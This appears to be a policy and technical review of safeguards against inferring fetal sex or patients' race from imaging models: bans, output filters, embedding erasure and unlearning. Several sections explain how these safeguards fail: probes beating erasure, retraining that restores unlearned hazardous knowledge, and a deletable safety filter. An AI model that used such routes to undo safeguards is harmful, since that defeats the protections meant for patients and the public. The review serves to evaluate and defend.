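The Supreme Court's call for strict enforcement is not an argument against letting health workers examine breasts with a device that can't image a fetus. The judges were considering incomplete records of scans on pregnant women, and this reform would not change those records or the ban on disclosure. The court's reasoning applies more directly to proposals to let more people use general-purpose scanners, since the covert networks already rely on portable machines.

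### What the record supports about use-bans

The best available estimate suggests that India's ban prevented a good part of the harm, even though the chance of punishment was tiny. A use-ban can evidently prevent some harm by keeping a service out of respectable clinics. It is less effective against people who can pay for an illegal scan, and they can now use blood tests for fetal DNA instead. Bans on certain inferences from X-rays could work the same way. Most hospitals and large companies would probably not run an illegal race classifier, however small the risk of discovery.

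South Korea's history suggests that a ban is most useful while demand is high and becomes unnecessary once demand disappears. That favours a ban with a built-in review, tied to some measure of the harm. For fetal sex, public birth statistics provide that measure and reveal evasion within a few years. A regulator who banned the inference of race from chest X-rays would have no such measure, because violations by hospitals or insurers would not change any national statistic. Nobody could then carry out a study like Nandi and Deolalikar's.

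In India, most of the harm to medical care came from the controls on machines and operators, and very little from the rule against telling families the sex of the fetus. A legislature that copied only the disclosure rule could avoid most of that harm. It is unknown whether it would also keep the benefit, because India introduced the two kinds of rule together in 1996 and tightened them together in 2003, and no evaluation has separated their effects.

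## Can an attribute be removed without harming diagnosis?

Removing an attribute from a model doesn't restrict who may own a scanner, so it avoids the damage that India's equipment rules caused. But it can also remove evidence of disease. How much is lost depends partly on how closely the attribute and the disease are associated among the patients.

When disease rates differ between groups, an embedding that keeps its linear signal for the disease can't hide group membership from linear classifiers overall and within each diagnosis at the same time, as He and colleagues proved.

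### Two groups with different disease rates

Suppose 80% of group A and 30% of group B have a disease. If we pick one person from each group at random, the person from A is sick and the person from B healthy 56% of the time, and both have the same diagnosis 38% of the time. Ties count as half, so the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75 for the group. In general it gives

(1 + β) / 2

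where β is the difference between the two disease rates, here 0.5.

Erasing the group across all patients means removing even this clue. If the disease score is 1 for sick people and 0 for healthy people, subtracting 0.5 from everyone in A makes the averages equal:

| | Share of A | Score in A | Share of B | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 80% | 0.5 | 30% | 1.0 |
| Healthy | 20% | −0.5 | 70% | 0 |
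| Average | | 0.3 | | 0.3 |

This prevents a linear probe fitted to all the patients from recovering the attribute, but someone who knows a patient's diagnosis can still infer it, because the groups' scores differ among the sick and among the healthy.

Another solution is to leave healthy people's scores at 0 and reduce the scores of sick people in A to 0.375. Both groups again average 0.3, but a sick person's score still reveals their group.

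No other adjustment escapes the problem. Suppose a score does hide the group within each diagnosis, so that sick people average g₁ and healthy people g₀ in both groups. The averages of A and B then differ by

(0.8g₁ + 0.2g₀) − (0.3g₁ + 0.7g₀) = 0.5(g₁ − g₀)

This is zero only if sick and healthy people have the same average, and then the score contains no linear signal for the disease.

Stronger erasure doesn't help. He and colleagues prove a matching result for embeddings that are completely independent of the group, meaning that even a neural network can't learn anything about the group from the embedding alone. If a score computed from such an embedding is informative about the disease, a person who knows the diagnosis can still learn something about the group from that score.

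If two groups have the same disease rate, removing group information need not harm diagnosis, but an eraser can still fail to remove it. Suppose half of group A and half of group B are sick, and the embedding is a single number that is 1 for sick people in B and healthy people in A, and 0 for everyone else. The number alone gives no information about the group, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can always work out the group from it.

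### Which patients lose accuracy

In the table above, every sick person still scores higher than every healthy person, so the diagnosis hasn't suffered. Real scores are noisy, however. The subtraction leaves a sick person in A only 0.5 above a healthy person in B, where the difference used to be 1, and noise will put them in the wrong order more often. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the chance that such a pair is in the right order is

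Φ((1 − β) × Φ⁻¹(a))

Here a is the AUROC for the disease within each group, Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With a = 0.90 and β = 0.5, the chance falls from 0.90 to 0.74 for a sick person in A and a healthy person in B, and rises to 0.97 for a sick person in B and a healthy person in A. If the groups are equally large, the first kind makes up 57% of all pairs of a sick and a healthy person, and the second only 6%. The overall AUROC therefore drops from 0.90 to 0.81.

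The loss of diagnostic accuracy mainly affects sick people in the group where the disease is more common. A hospital that removed the attribute to protect that group could miss more disease in it.

### Faces and chest tubes

He and colleagues needed many pairs of labelled traits to study how the strength of the association matters, and medical collections rarely have them. They instead used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs. In each of 85 pairs, one trait was the authorised task and the other was the secret. Smiling and high cheekbones were the most closely associated pair. Four general-purpose encoders produced the embeddings.

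After LEACE was applied, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the faces used to fit the eraser and about 0.54 to 0.55 on new ones, but neural networks still scored 0.86 to 0.90. Attackers who also knew the task label did about as well among faces with the same label, and more than 91% of the original conditional leakage remained with every encoder. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports a similar weakness in text embeddings, where, on one collection, most erasers passed the linear test but left high leakage within each task class.

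The bell-curve formula predicted the loss on the authorised task well. When He and colleagues applied it to the embeddings before erasure, its predictions for pairs of people from different groups were off by about 0.003 on average. Erasure lowered linear classifiers' AUROC on these pairs by 0.031 to 0.039 in the one-third of cases with the strongest associations.

Task-Conditional LEACE, which equalises the groups separately within each task label, avoided about two thirds of that loss. For weakly associated traits, it did slightly worse than ordinary LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions from the embedding, whereas LEACE removes only one. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

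The medical test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. The tube stands in for a protected attribute, but unlike race, a doctor can see it in the image. It is also closely tied to the diagnosis, since 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a pneumothorax and only 11% of the others do. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

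These are the AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO:

| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | Task-Conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, across all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

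The second row is grounds for rejecting the LEACE embeddings, but an auditor who looked only at the first row would approve them, because 0.804 is below the score achievable from the diagnosis alone. The same auditor would conclude that the task-conditional version leaks more, although the two versions leak almost equally within each diagnosis.

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176, and the task-conditional version lowered it by 0.042. As the theory predicts, LEACE reduced performance most for patients with both the disease and the tube. The AUROC for telling these treated pneumothoraces from X-rays with neither the disease nor the tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614, while the AUROC for untreated ones fell from 0.886 to 0.808.

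The harm might be limited in this case, because doctors already know about a pneumothorax they have treated. If the attribute were race, the same pattern would affect patients with undiagnosed disease.

A hospital that expects recipients to use neural networks has less reason to worry about accuracy, since those networks lost only about 0.02. But it also gets less protection, because an attacker can use a neural network too, and neither version of LEACE stopped attackers who did.

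Another method, post-hoc orthogonalisation, did worse than no erasure. It uses each patient's own attribute label to subtract the average difference between the groups. This raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within each diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944, and the increase was larger for the encoder BiomedCLIP. Like the 0.5 in the example above, the subtraction shifts everyone in one group by the same amount, which makes the attribute easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

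The medical evidence comes from one pair of labels at one hospital. Each test set had only 34 X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax, and the task-conditional eraser had about 100 such images to learn from. These small samples probably explain why it blocked linear attackers no better than LEACE on new patients. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same embeddings the hospital would release, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis did no better than chance against the task-conditional eraser but scored 0.53 to 0.56 against LEACE.

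### Linear erasure of sex, race and age

Askari and Golnari worked with actual protected attributes in chest X-rays from Stanford. They measured how strongly three encoders encode each attribute, using linear probes:

| Encoder | Sex | Race | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| RAD-DINO | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

They then used LEACE to erase all three attributes together from the BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO embeddings and trained new probes, whose settings differed slightly from the first set:

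| Encoder and attribute | Linear probe, before and after | Neural network, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893 → 0.564 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
| BiomedCLIP, race | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.683 → 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP, age | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.820 → 0.561 |
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998 → 0.683 | 0.998 → 0.994 |
| RAD-DINO, race | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.804 → 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO, age | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.853 → 0.692 |

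Sex was the hardest attribute to erase, especially from RAD-DINO. Predictions of race and age worsened much more, but a larger network or more training data might recover more of that information.

Diagnostic AUROC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. LEACE removed age, sex and race together, so these figures don't show how much of the loss came from each.

Erasure made diagnosis more equal between age groups. Before erasure, a classifier using BiomedCLIP embeddings labelled sick patients as healthy more often when they were under 40 than when they were 60 to 80, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. Erasure reduced that gap to 5.4 points, and reduced the gap for RAD-DINO from 13.6 to 10.1. Each estimate rests on three training runs. A plausible explanation is that the classifiers had treated looking young as a sign of health.

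Erasure did not help every group. With BiomedCLIP, sick patients aged 80 or over had been slightly less likely than the 60-to-80 group to be called healthy, and erasure made them 3.5 points more likely. The gap between Black and White patients roughly halved with BiomedCLIP, though chance could explain that change, and barely changed with RAD-DINO.

With both encoders, erasure did not change the risk that an attacker could work out which patients a classifier was trained on. How strongly an embedding encoded a patient's sex, race or age did not predict that patient's risk either. The risk was higher for patients with unusual findings and for those whose X-rays resembled few others.

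The length of training affected the attacker's success far more than erasure did. With a neural network trained on RAD-DINO embeddings, the attacker's AUROC was 0.907 after 30 passes through the data and 0.694 after five, while diagnostic accuracy was the same. A hospital worried about this risk should therefore train its classifiers for less time and not expect erasure to help.

Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE on all 15,000 patients in their sample, including the 3,000 they used for testing. They were studying what erasure does rather than proposing a product, but including the test patients probably makes the method look more effective than it is. If a hospital applied the formula to new patients, linear probes would probably recover more of the erased information than the table shows, and the improvement for younger patients may also be smaller.

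### Removing more than the linear part

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tried to remove information about sex more thoroughly from networks that detect fluid in the lung tissue (oedema) or an enlarged heart. They first deleted half of the diseased women's X-rays so that disease rates differed between women and men. In the resulting test set, 20.5% of women's images and 30.9% of men's showed oedema. They then used another network to adjust the embeddings so that women's and men's had nearly the same distribution, either across all patients or within each diagnosis.

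| Condition and treatment of the embeddings | Diagnostic AUROC | Best probe for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Oedema, original | 0.839 | 0.978 |
| Oedema, matched across all patients | 0.830 | 0.623 |
| Oedema, matched within each diagnosis | 0.834 | 0.596 |
| Enlarged heart, original | 0.848 | 0.978 |
| Enlarged heart, matched across all patients | 0.840 | 0.644 |
| Enlarged heart, matched within each diagnosis | 0.844 | 0.617 |

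Removing most of the information about sex lowered AUROC by less than 0.01, but it also made the predicted risks less accurate. AUROC does not capture this because it measures only how patients rank. After matching across all patients, the average predicted risk of oedema was about 27% for both sexes, which is too high for the women and too low for the men. Matching within each diagnosis left smaller errors of the same kind, about five percentage points for women and two for men. A hospital could correct the risks separately for each sex, but it would need to know each patient's sex to do so.

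Stronger removal wasn't always fairer either. For oedema, moderate matching across all patients cut the difference in error rates between the sexes from 0.102 to 0.019, but the strongest setting cut it only to 0.048. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) describes a training method that partially removes demographic information. It reduced the demographic structure in the embeddings by 59%, on the paper's own measure, and average diagnostic AUROC fell slightly. The average difference in error rates between eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity fell from 15.4 to 10.9 percentage points.

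A hospital that shares embeddings needs probes to fail completely, and there the costs rise. Parikh and colleagues compared 51 configurations of many methods on oedema, this time without deleting any X-rays:

| Method | Diagnostic AUROC | Probe for sex |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| LEACE | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| Penalty on differences between the sexes' distributions | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
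| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |
| Releasing only a disease score, made without using sex | 0.825–0.829 | 0.510–0.512 |

Parikh and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and they caution that the results don't reflect general limits of the methods. They tested adversarial training more thoroughly, but it also failed to hide sex, which probes still predicted with a score of about 0.95.

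Obliviator, the nonlinear eraser, hid sex almost perfectly but lowered diagnostic AUROC by more than 0.08. The conflict that He and colleagues proved can't account for this loss. Calculating back from the deleted images gives original oedema rates of about 34% in women's X-rays and 31% in men's. For rates this close, the bell-curve formula predicts a loss of less than 0.001. The last row of the table also shows that a good diagnosis of oedema can reveal almost nothing about sex. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the difficulty of removing sex from an entire embedding, which describes the whole chest and has many features that differ between women and men.

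Better methods or encoders might reduce that loss. When Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on text, it preserved more useful information when the embeddings came from more capable language models. Nobody has yet shown the same for X-rays.

### Which attributes look separable from diagnosis

Sex looks separable from most chest diagnoses in principle. Kim and colleagues removed the linearly encoded information about sex with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy, and a disease score can reveal little about sex. In practice, a hospital releasing whole embeddings must either leave sex readable by a neural network or accept a substantial loss of accuracy.

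There is less evidence on race. Kim's team found that removing the linear part of the race information barely affected diagnosis. In Askari and Golnari's study, a neural network probe's ability to predict race fell further than its ability to predict sex. But none of these experiments removed race completely from X-ray embeddings, so how that would affect diagnosis is unknown. The effect would probably vary between hospitals, because the difference in disease rates between racial groups depends on each hospital's patients.

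Age is harder to separate from disease because many diseases become more common as people get older. In *Shortcut or Overlap*, removing age and sex lowered the AUROC for pleural effusion by 0.013 to 0.022, mostly because the classifiers could no longer use the higher rate of illness among older people. A hospital that wants fairness can erase age from the embedding and let the doctor take the patient's age into account, but one that wants to keep age secret can at best hide age differences among patients with the same diagnosis.

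Removal fails most clearly for chest tubes. At a β of 0.77, hiding the tube from linear probes across all patients ruins a linear classifier for pneumothorax. If the tube is hidden only within each diagnosis, the diagnosis itself is still a strong clue that a tube is present. Other signs of treatment, such as a pacemaker in a patient with heart disease, would probably pose the same problem.

None of these studies used ultrasound. Removing information about fetal sex should do little harm to a task such as estimating gestational age, because boys and girls are about equally common at every week of pregnancy. Sex could still be as hard to remove from an embedding of the whole scan as from an embedding of a chest X-ray. When a doctor suspects a disorder of sexual development, the genital anatomy is the evidence for the diagnosis, so removing it would defeat the purpose of the scan.

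## Which safeguards survive a determined user

A relative watching a scan and a laboratory with a file of embeddings need different things to get a forbidden answer, so any judgment of a safeguard has to specify which of them it must stop.

### From the screen to the weights

A relative who watches the screen depends on what the device shows and what the sonographer says. An output filter works well against this relative, since even the medical expert in Borundiya's test could rarely name the sex, and an untrained person would presumably do worse. A filter can't block the sonographer's remarks, but a use-ban covers them. Erasing sex from a model's embeddings doesn't change the image on the screen. Unlearning might stop a model from answering a question about the sex, but a relative who can see the scan doesn't need to ask the model.

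The operator can keep scanning until the filter misses a clear view, and even the best filter tested so far would probably miss one over a long scan. A ban is a stronger deterrent, at least for an operator who has a medical licence and a registered machine to lose and whose customer may be a decoy. People who run covert scans on unregistered machines have less to lose. Erasure and unlearning affect only operators who rely on software because they can't read the image themselves.

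A filter on the model's displayed output doesn't stop someone who holds the embeddings. Erasure is designed for this user, but it only partly works, because a neural network can still recognise sex after linear erasure, and stronger erasure lowers diagnostic accuracy. Unlearning may stop a model from giving an answer while leaving the information in its embeddings. A ban also applies to this user, and a research partner that has signed a data agreement has a reputation to protect, but an inspector would struggle to find a probe on a private computer. The hospital also can't take the embeddings back, so they have to resist every probe trained on them later, including better ones than exist today.

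A user with the weights can switch off most protections. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program whose early versions had a safety filter that users could disable by deleting a few lines of code. Linear erasure is just as easy to avoid, because a user who runs the encoder can skip the erasure step. Unlearning is harder to avoid because it changes the weights.

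### Can a deleted skill come back?

A model relearns when further training brings back a skill it had unlearned. Most of the evidence comes from language models that researchers have made to forget facts. The researchers test a model on multiple-choice questions, train it a little more and test it again.

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training could undo three unlearning methods, one of them their own. The original language model answered 64.3% of questions about hazardous biology correctly. Each method lowered this to about 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Brief further training then restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. For the two older methods, training on general encyclopedia articles was enough. The new method resisted that training better, but it did not resist training on related scientific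 papers.

McKinney and colleagues also tested a way to restore the forgetting after somebody has retrained an unlearned model. The developer stores the changes that unlearning made to the weights and applies them again. This restored part of the forgetting, and their own method recovered the most. Reapplying the changes suits a company that trains and hosts a model for customers without giving them the weights. It does not protect a model whose weights are public, because a user who wants the skill has no reason to do it.

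Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, offer an explanation for why unlearning is so easily reversed. Unlearning can make a model less likely to name Paris as the capital of France by damaging its general knowledge of what a capital is. In their example, unlearning the fact about Paris also caused 84% as much unlearning of the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Later training on other texts repairs the general knowledge, which also restores the fact about Paris. Their method therefore filters out whatever many texts have in common before it changes the weights. They found that forgetting usually lasted if the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by less than 0.1%, and that any forgetting beyond that point was usually reversible.

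In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) refined this approach. Retraining first restores the main directions in which a model's internal numbers vary, so they steered the changes away from those directions. They made a model forget a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. Any tested facts that returned must have survived in the weights, since the retraining never supplied them.

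In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied visual knowledge, which is closer to medical imaging. They taught a model about invented people, each with a portrait, and then made it forget the faces but keep the written facts by changing only the part of the model that processes images. They then attacked the result by retraining the model on a fifth of the forgotten material.

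| Forgotten material and method | Accuracy before | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity facts, older method | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Cybersecurity facts, Sondej and Yang's method | 57.6% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| The same method with the 2026 refinement | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |
| Faces, first rival method | 45.8% | 29.1% | 37.4% | 50% |
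| Faces, second rival method | 45.8% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 60% |
| Faces, Wang's method | 45.8% | 29.3% | 30.6% | 8% |

The newer methods resist retraining better, and in the cybersecurity test the refined method left the model's general knowledge almost intact. The face result is less impressive than it looks, because the model had recognised fewer than half of the faces to begin with and the attacker had little material. Xiao and colleagues did not test other ways to recover knowledge, such as cleverly worded questions. They advise developers to add independent audits and access controls rather than rely on unlearning as a complete guarantee.

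These four papers used no medical images, and inferring a patient's sex differs from remembering a fact. Nobody can work out an invented person's occupation from other people's occupations, so a model that has truly lost that fact can regain it only if somebody supplies it again. But every new X-ray contains evidence of the patient's sex. If researchers repeated Xiao's test with patients in place of facts, training the model on 80% of the patients would teach it to recognise sex in the other 20%, so even a perfectly unlearned model would fail the test. An encoder with random weights could fail it too.

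Sondej and Yang's condition is that forgetting must leave everything else almost untouched. This is also harder to achieve when a model must forget how to infer a patient's sex than when it must forget a single fact, because a diagnostic model needs some of the same features that reveal sex.

Unlearning could still make the forbidden attribute harder to infer. A user who could previously just query the model would need labelled images, some computing power and the skill to retrain it. That would stop many casual users but not a hospital or company with its own engineers.

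### The four safeguards compared

In the table, E marks cells based on an experiment, F marks cells based on field data or a documented case, and A marks cells based on argument.

| The user | Use-ban | Output filter | Erased embeddings | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the screen | Keeps many clinics from telling (F) | Hides most revealing images (E) | No effect on a picture (A) | No effect on a picture (A) |
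| Operates the device | Deters licensed operators more than covert ones (F) | Probably fails during a long scan (A, from measured miss rates) | No effect on a picture (A) | Stops only those who rely on the model to read the scan (A) |
| Holds embeddings | Applies, but is hard to enforce (A) | No effect (E) | Blocks most linear probes, but blocks neural networks only at a cost in accuracy (E) | May hide the answer but not the information (A) |
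| Holds the weights | Applies, but is hard to enforce (A) | The user can delete it (F) | The user can leave it out (A) | Usually reversible, though newer methods resist when the target is a fact (E) |
| Holds the images and another model | Applies, but is hard to enforce (A) | No effect (E) | No effect (E) | No effect (E) |

Only the ban applies to all five users, but no one has measured its effect on the last three. All the field data on bans concern fetal sex, and most of the removal experiments used chest X-rays, faces and text. The entries for the last user are based on the work of Gichoya's team, who trained their own networks.

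### Other ways to get the same answer

A user who can't get the answer from a protected model can often get it elsewhere. Someone who wants a patient's race may find it in the hospital record. For fetal sex, the alternatives are an ordinary scanner, a sonographer willing to disclose it, and a test of the mother's blood.

The blood test relies on fragments of DNA from the placenta in the mother's bloodstream. By about the tenth week of pregnancy, these fragments make up roughly a tenth of the loose DNA in her blood. Women normally have no Y chromosome, so fragments of one suggest that the fetus is male.

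*Discrepancies Between Sex Prediction and Fetal Sex After Prenatal Noninvasive Cell-Free DNA* (Witchel, Rajkovic and Yatsenko, 2025) reports that the cell-free DNA blood test predicts fetal sex with about 99.6% accuracy from the tenth week of pregnancy, compared with about 91% for ultrasound in the first trimester and 99.5% in the second. The blood test can be wrong if the woman has received an organ from a male donor, if a male twin died early in the pregnancy, or if the sample contains too little fetal DNA.

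Older tests were somewhat less accurate. Wright, Wei and colleagues (2012), in *Non-invasive prenatal diagnostic test accuracy for fetal sex using cell-free DNA*, combined 90 studies of 9,965 pregnancies and found a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 98.9%. Both figures varied little from week to week.

Svirsky, Sharabi-Nov and colleagues compared the blood test with ultrasound in women expecting twins (*High sensitivity and specificity in fetal gender identification in the first trimester*, 2023). The blood test was right about the Y chromosome in all 95 pregnancies they could check. In the first trimester, two experienced sonographers correctly identified the sex of 79.7% of the fetuses, but only 54.2% of the smallest ones. With twins, though, the blood test shows only whether at least one is a boy.

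In the United States, two professional bodies recommend non-invasive prenatal testing, a blood test, to all pregnant women, mainly to find chromosomal disorders. *Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing (NIPT)*, a 2023 review, reports that laboratories in India have offered the test since 2012 and that the PCPNDT Act regulates it. *Sex selection and non-invasive prenatal testing* (Bowman-Smart, Savulescu and colleagues, 2019) reported that ultrasound was still the main way for parents to learn the sex of the fetus, and that the blood test cost more.

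Families can also get around a national ban by sending a blood sample out of the country. In March 2025, customs officers in Shenzhen found 527 tubes of blood inside a loudspeaker in the back of a car. Each tube came with a form requesting a fetal sex test from a laboratory outside mainland China. A state television report, 央视财经's *央视曝光：3.8万份孕妇血样，被偷运出境* (2026), describes what investigators found over the following year. Agents recruited pregnant women online and through acquaintances, sent someone to their homes to draw blood, and posted the samples to the border region. Couriers then smuggled the samples out on their bodies, in luggage or in cars. 星島日報's *深圳破獲跨境走私孕婦血液案 37人被捕涉逾四萬份血樣* (2026), a newspaper report on the case, names Hong Kong as the destination.

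Each woman paid 1,500 to 3,500 yuan, roughly 210 to 500 US dollars. The laboratory charged about 300 yuan and the courier 20 to 30, so most of the money went to the organisers and agents. The police arrested 37 people in January 2026. They found that the gangs had smuggled out more than 38,000 samples, and intercepted about 2,000 others, so roughly 95% of the known samples got through. 愛傳媒's *3.8萬份孕婦血樣遭走私出境 深圳破獲跨境黑色產業鏈* (2026) mentions an earlier Guangzhou case in which a gang operating across 23 provinces smuggled out more than 100,000 samples.

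No change to an ultrasound machine or an imaging model could have stopped these tests. Suppose a family has a 30% chance of getting the answer from a scanner and a 60% chance of arranging a blood test. If the two chances are independent, a family that tries both succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.72

A safeguard that halved the scanner's chance to 15% would lower the total only to 66%. A perfect one would lower it to 60%.

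Not every family can afford the alternative or knows how to arrange it, and India's ban already seems to constrain poorer households more than rich ones. Anderljung and Hazell similarly argue that reducing the number of people who can misuse software that designs toxic molecules is worthwhile, even if some can build their own version. For imaging models, the benefit depends on how much harder or more expensive the alternative is.

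### When a restriction is worth its cost

Any restriction on a tool also gets in the way of people who use it lawfully. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose multiplying two ratios to assess it:

value ratio × targetedness ratio

The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from lawful use. The targetedness ratio is the share of the harm the restriction prevents divided by the share of the benefit it removes. Their product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a restriction is worthwhile if the product is above 1.

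Suppose the harm from forbidden disclosures is a tenth of the medical benefit of ultrasound. A filter that prevents half of the disclosures and loses 2% of the benefit has a targetedness ratio of 25, and multiplying this by the ratio of harm to benefit gives 2.5. Now suppose four out of five people blocked by the filter get a blood test instead. The filter then prevents only 10% of the harm, the product falls to 0.5, and patients would be better off without the filter. These numbers are invented, but a regulator who ignores substitutes can reach the wrong decision in this way.

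The same calculation supports exempting probes that can't image a fetus. They cause no forbidden disclosures, so the value ratio is zero and no restriction on them can do more good than harm.

Anderljung and Hazell name three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting a capability: measures at later stages don't work well enough, the harm is large, and there is a known way to restrict misuse without much effect on lawful use. Otherwise, restrictions are imprecise, because whoever imposes them knows little about what a user will do. Societies mostly deal with intentional harm by punishing it afterwards.

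Shared embeddings meet the first condition better than scanners do, because a probe leaves little for an inspector to find. Whether they meet the third condition depends on which attribute the hospital wants to hide and how closely it is tied to the diagnosis. Scanners meet the second condition, but India's controls on machines and operators failed the third in rural areas.

In *Protecting society from AI misuse*, the journal version of the paper, Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) add that regulators can restrict another step the harm depends on, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. For fetal sex, that step is abortion. South Korea's Constitutional Court preferred to regulate abortion, but such a rule would be hard to enforce in India.

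The policy researcher Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that powerful capabilities spread sooner or later, and that delaying them is useful mainly because it gives people time to prepare defences. On that view, a limit on scanners is most useful if the government uses the time to reduce the preference for sons, which faded in South Korea.

Mills (2024), in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, accepts technical restrictions only to prevent accidental misuse or to protect other people's rights by proportionate means. A mask that keeps a clinic from revealing fetal sex by mistake clearly serves the first purpose. Erasing race from embeddings arguably serves the second, because a recipient who infers a patient's race intrudes on that patient's privacy. Preventing deliberate disclosure of fetal sex is harder to justify on either ground, because the parents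 want the information and supporters of India's ban appeal more to the dignity of women in general than to the rights of one identifiable person.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving different users different capabilities instead of allowing or blocking each capability for everyone. This would suit a doctor who needs to examine a fetus's genitals for a suspected disorder of sexual development. It would do less to stop illegal fetal sex tests in India, because some of the people selling the results are qualified radiologists, who would pass a check that they are doctors.

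### What a failed safeguard leaves behind

Breaking a ban creates an offence to investigate and sometimes leaves evidence. The smugglers in Shenzhen who sent blood for sex testing needed request forms to tell the laboratory what to test and parcel slips to get the samples there. The driver couldn't say where the blood had come from, so investigators compared these papers with those from smaller seizures. Similar packaging and addresses led them to suspect a single gang. The case went to prosecutors as smuggling of human genetic material, so the authorities didn't need to rely on the ban on sex testing. A sonographer who reveals the sex with a nod leaves no such records.

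When a filter misses a frame, it usually leaves no record of the failure, because software that doesn't recognise the genital region can't log that it left the region uncovered. An inspector could discover the miss only from a recording of the original images, which the clinic would have to keep from its staff because it would show the forbidden attribute. Tampering is easier to detect if the manufacturer seals the device and the law makes a broken seal an offence.

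The developer also gets no sign when erasure fails or when someone undoes unlearning by retraining a downloaded model. If the developer hosts the model, it can at least see who asks for further training and what data they send, and it can restore the unlearning afterwards, as McKinney's team did.

Anderljung and Hazell regard visibility into how a model is used as a main advantage of offering it only through an interface. The owner can log each output and who requested it, which helps investigators even when nobody prevented the misuse. The owner can also learn more from a pattern of requests than from a single one. One request for embeddings of 50 patients looks like ordinary research, while a request for an entire archive by a customer with no matching project would justify asking why. Logging barely disturbs lawful users, although a log of medical requests is itself sensitive.

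### Combining safeguards

Two safeguards on the same route can reinforce each other. If an operator has a 20% chance of defeating a device's protection and inspectors miss 90% of tampering attempts, the operator obtains the forbidden attribute undetected 18% of the time. This assumes the two failures are independent, which they may not be, since an operator skilled enough to open the device is probably also good at hiding the tampering.

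The most promising combination for prenatal care is registration plus a blind-sweep device that shows no picture and returns only approved results. The operator would have no image to freeze or search. Registration would tie each device to an owner, and an inspector could check the device's seal and compare the number of recorded scans with the number of pregnant patients.

The recorder would have to be built into the device, because operators in Kolhapur could easily detach the external recorders. The case for the combination is also based on reasoning rather than test results, because the blind-sweep studies didn't test resistance to tampering.

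This device wouldn't reduce the number of illegal tests, because ordinary portable scanners and blood tests would still exist. It would make more scans available without creating many new opportunities for misuse, but only if India adopted stricter rules for the device and looser rules about who can use it. If the state registered the new devices but still allowed only radiologists and specially trained obstetricians to use them, villages without such doctors would gain nothing. Patients would still need a full scan for anything the device wasn't built to report.

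A hospital that shares X-ray data can limit access in a similar way. It can keep the images and embeddings, run the partner's software on its own computers and release only the disease scores. In the experiment by Parikh's team, scores made without using sex revealed almost nothing about it, and accuracy fell much less than with nonlinear erasure. But partners could no longer use the data for tasks that the hospital hadn't approved.

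If partners need embeddings, the hospital can erase the attribute from them within each diagnosis and have the partners sign an agreement not to infer it. The erasure stops simple classifiers from using the attribute accidentally, and the agreement makes a deliberate probe a breach of contract. Neither would stop the hospital's own staff, who have the images, the weights and usually the patients' recorded race. For staff, the available safeguards are a rule against misuse and an audit of how well the model diagnoses each group. The rule has to let the auditors see the race data.
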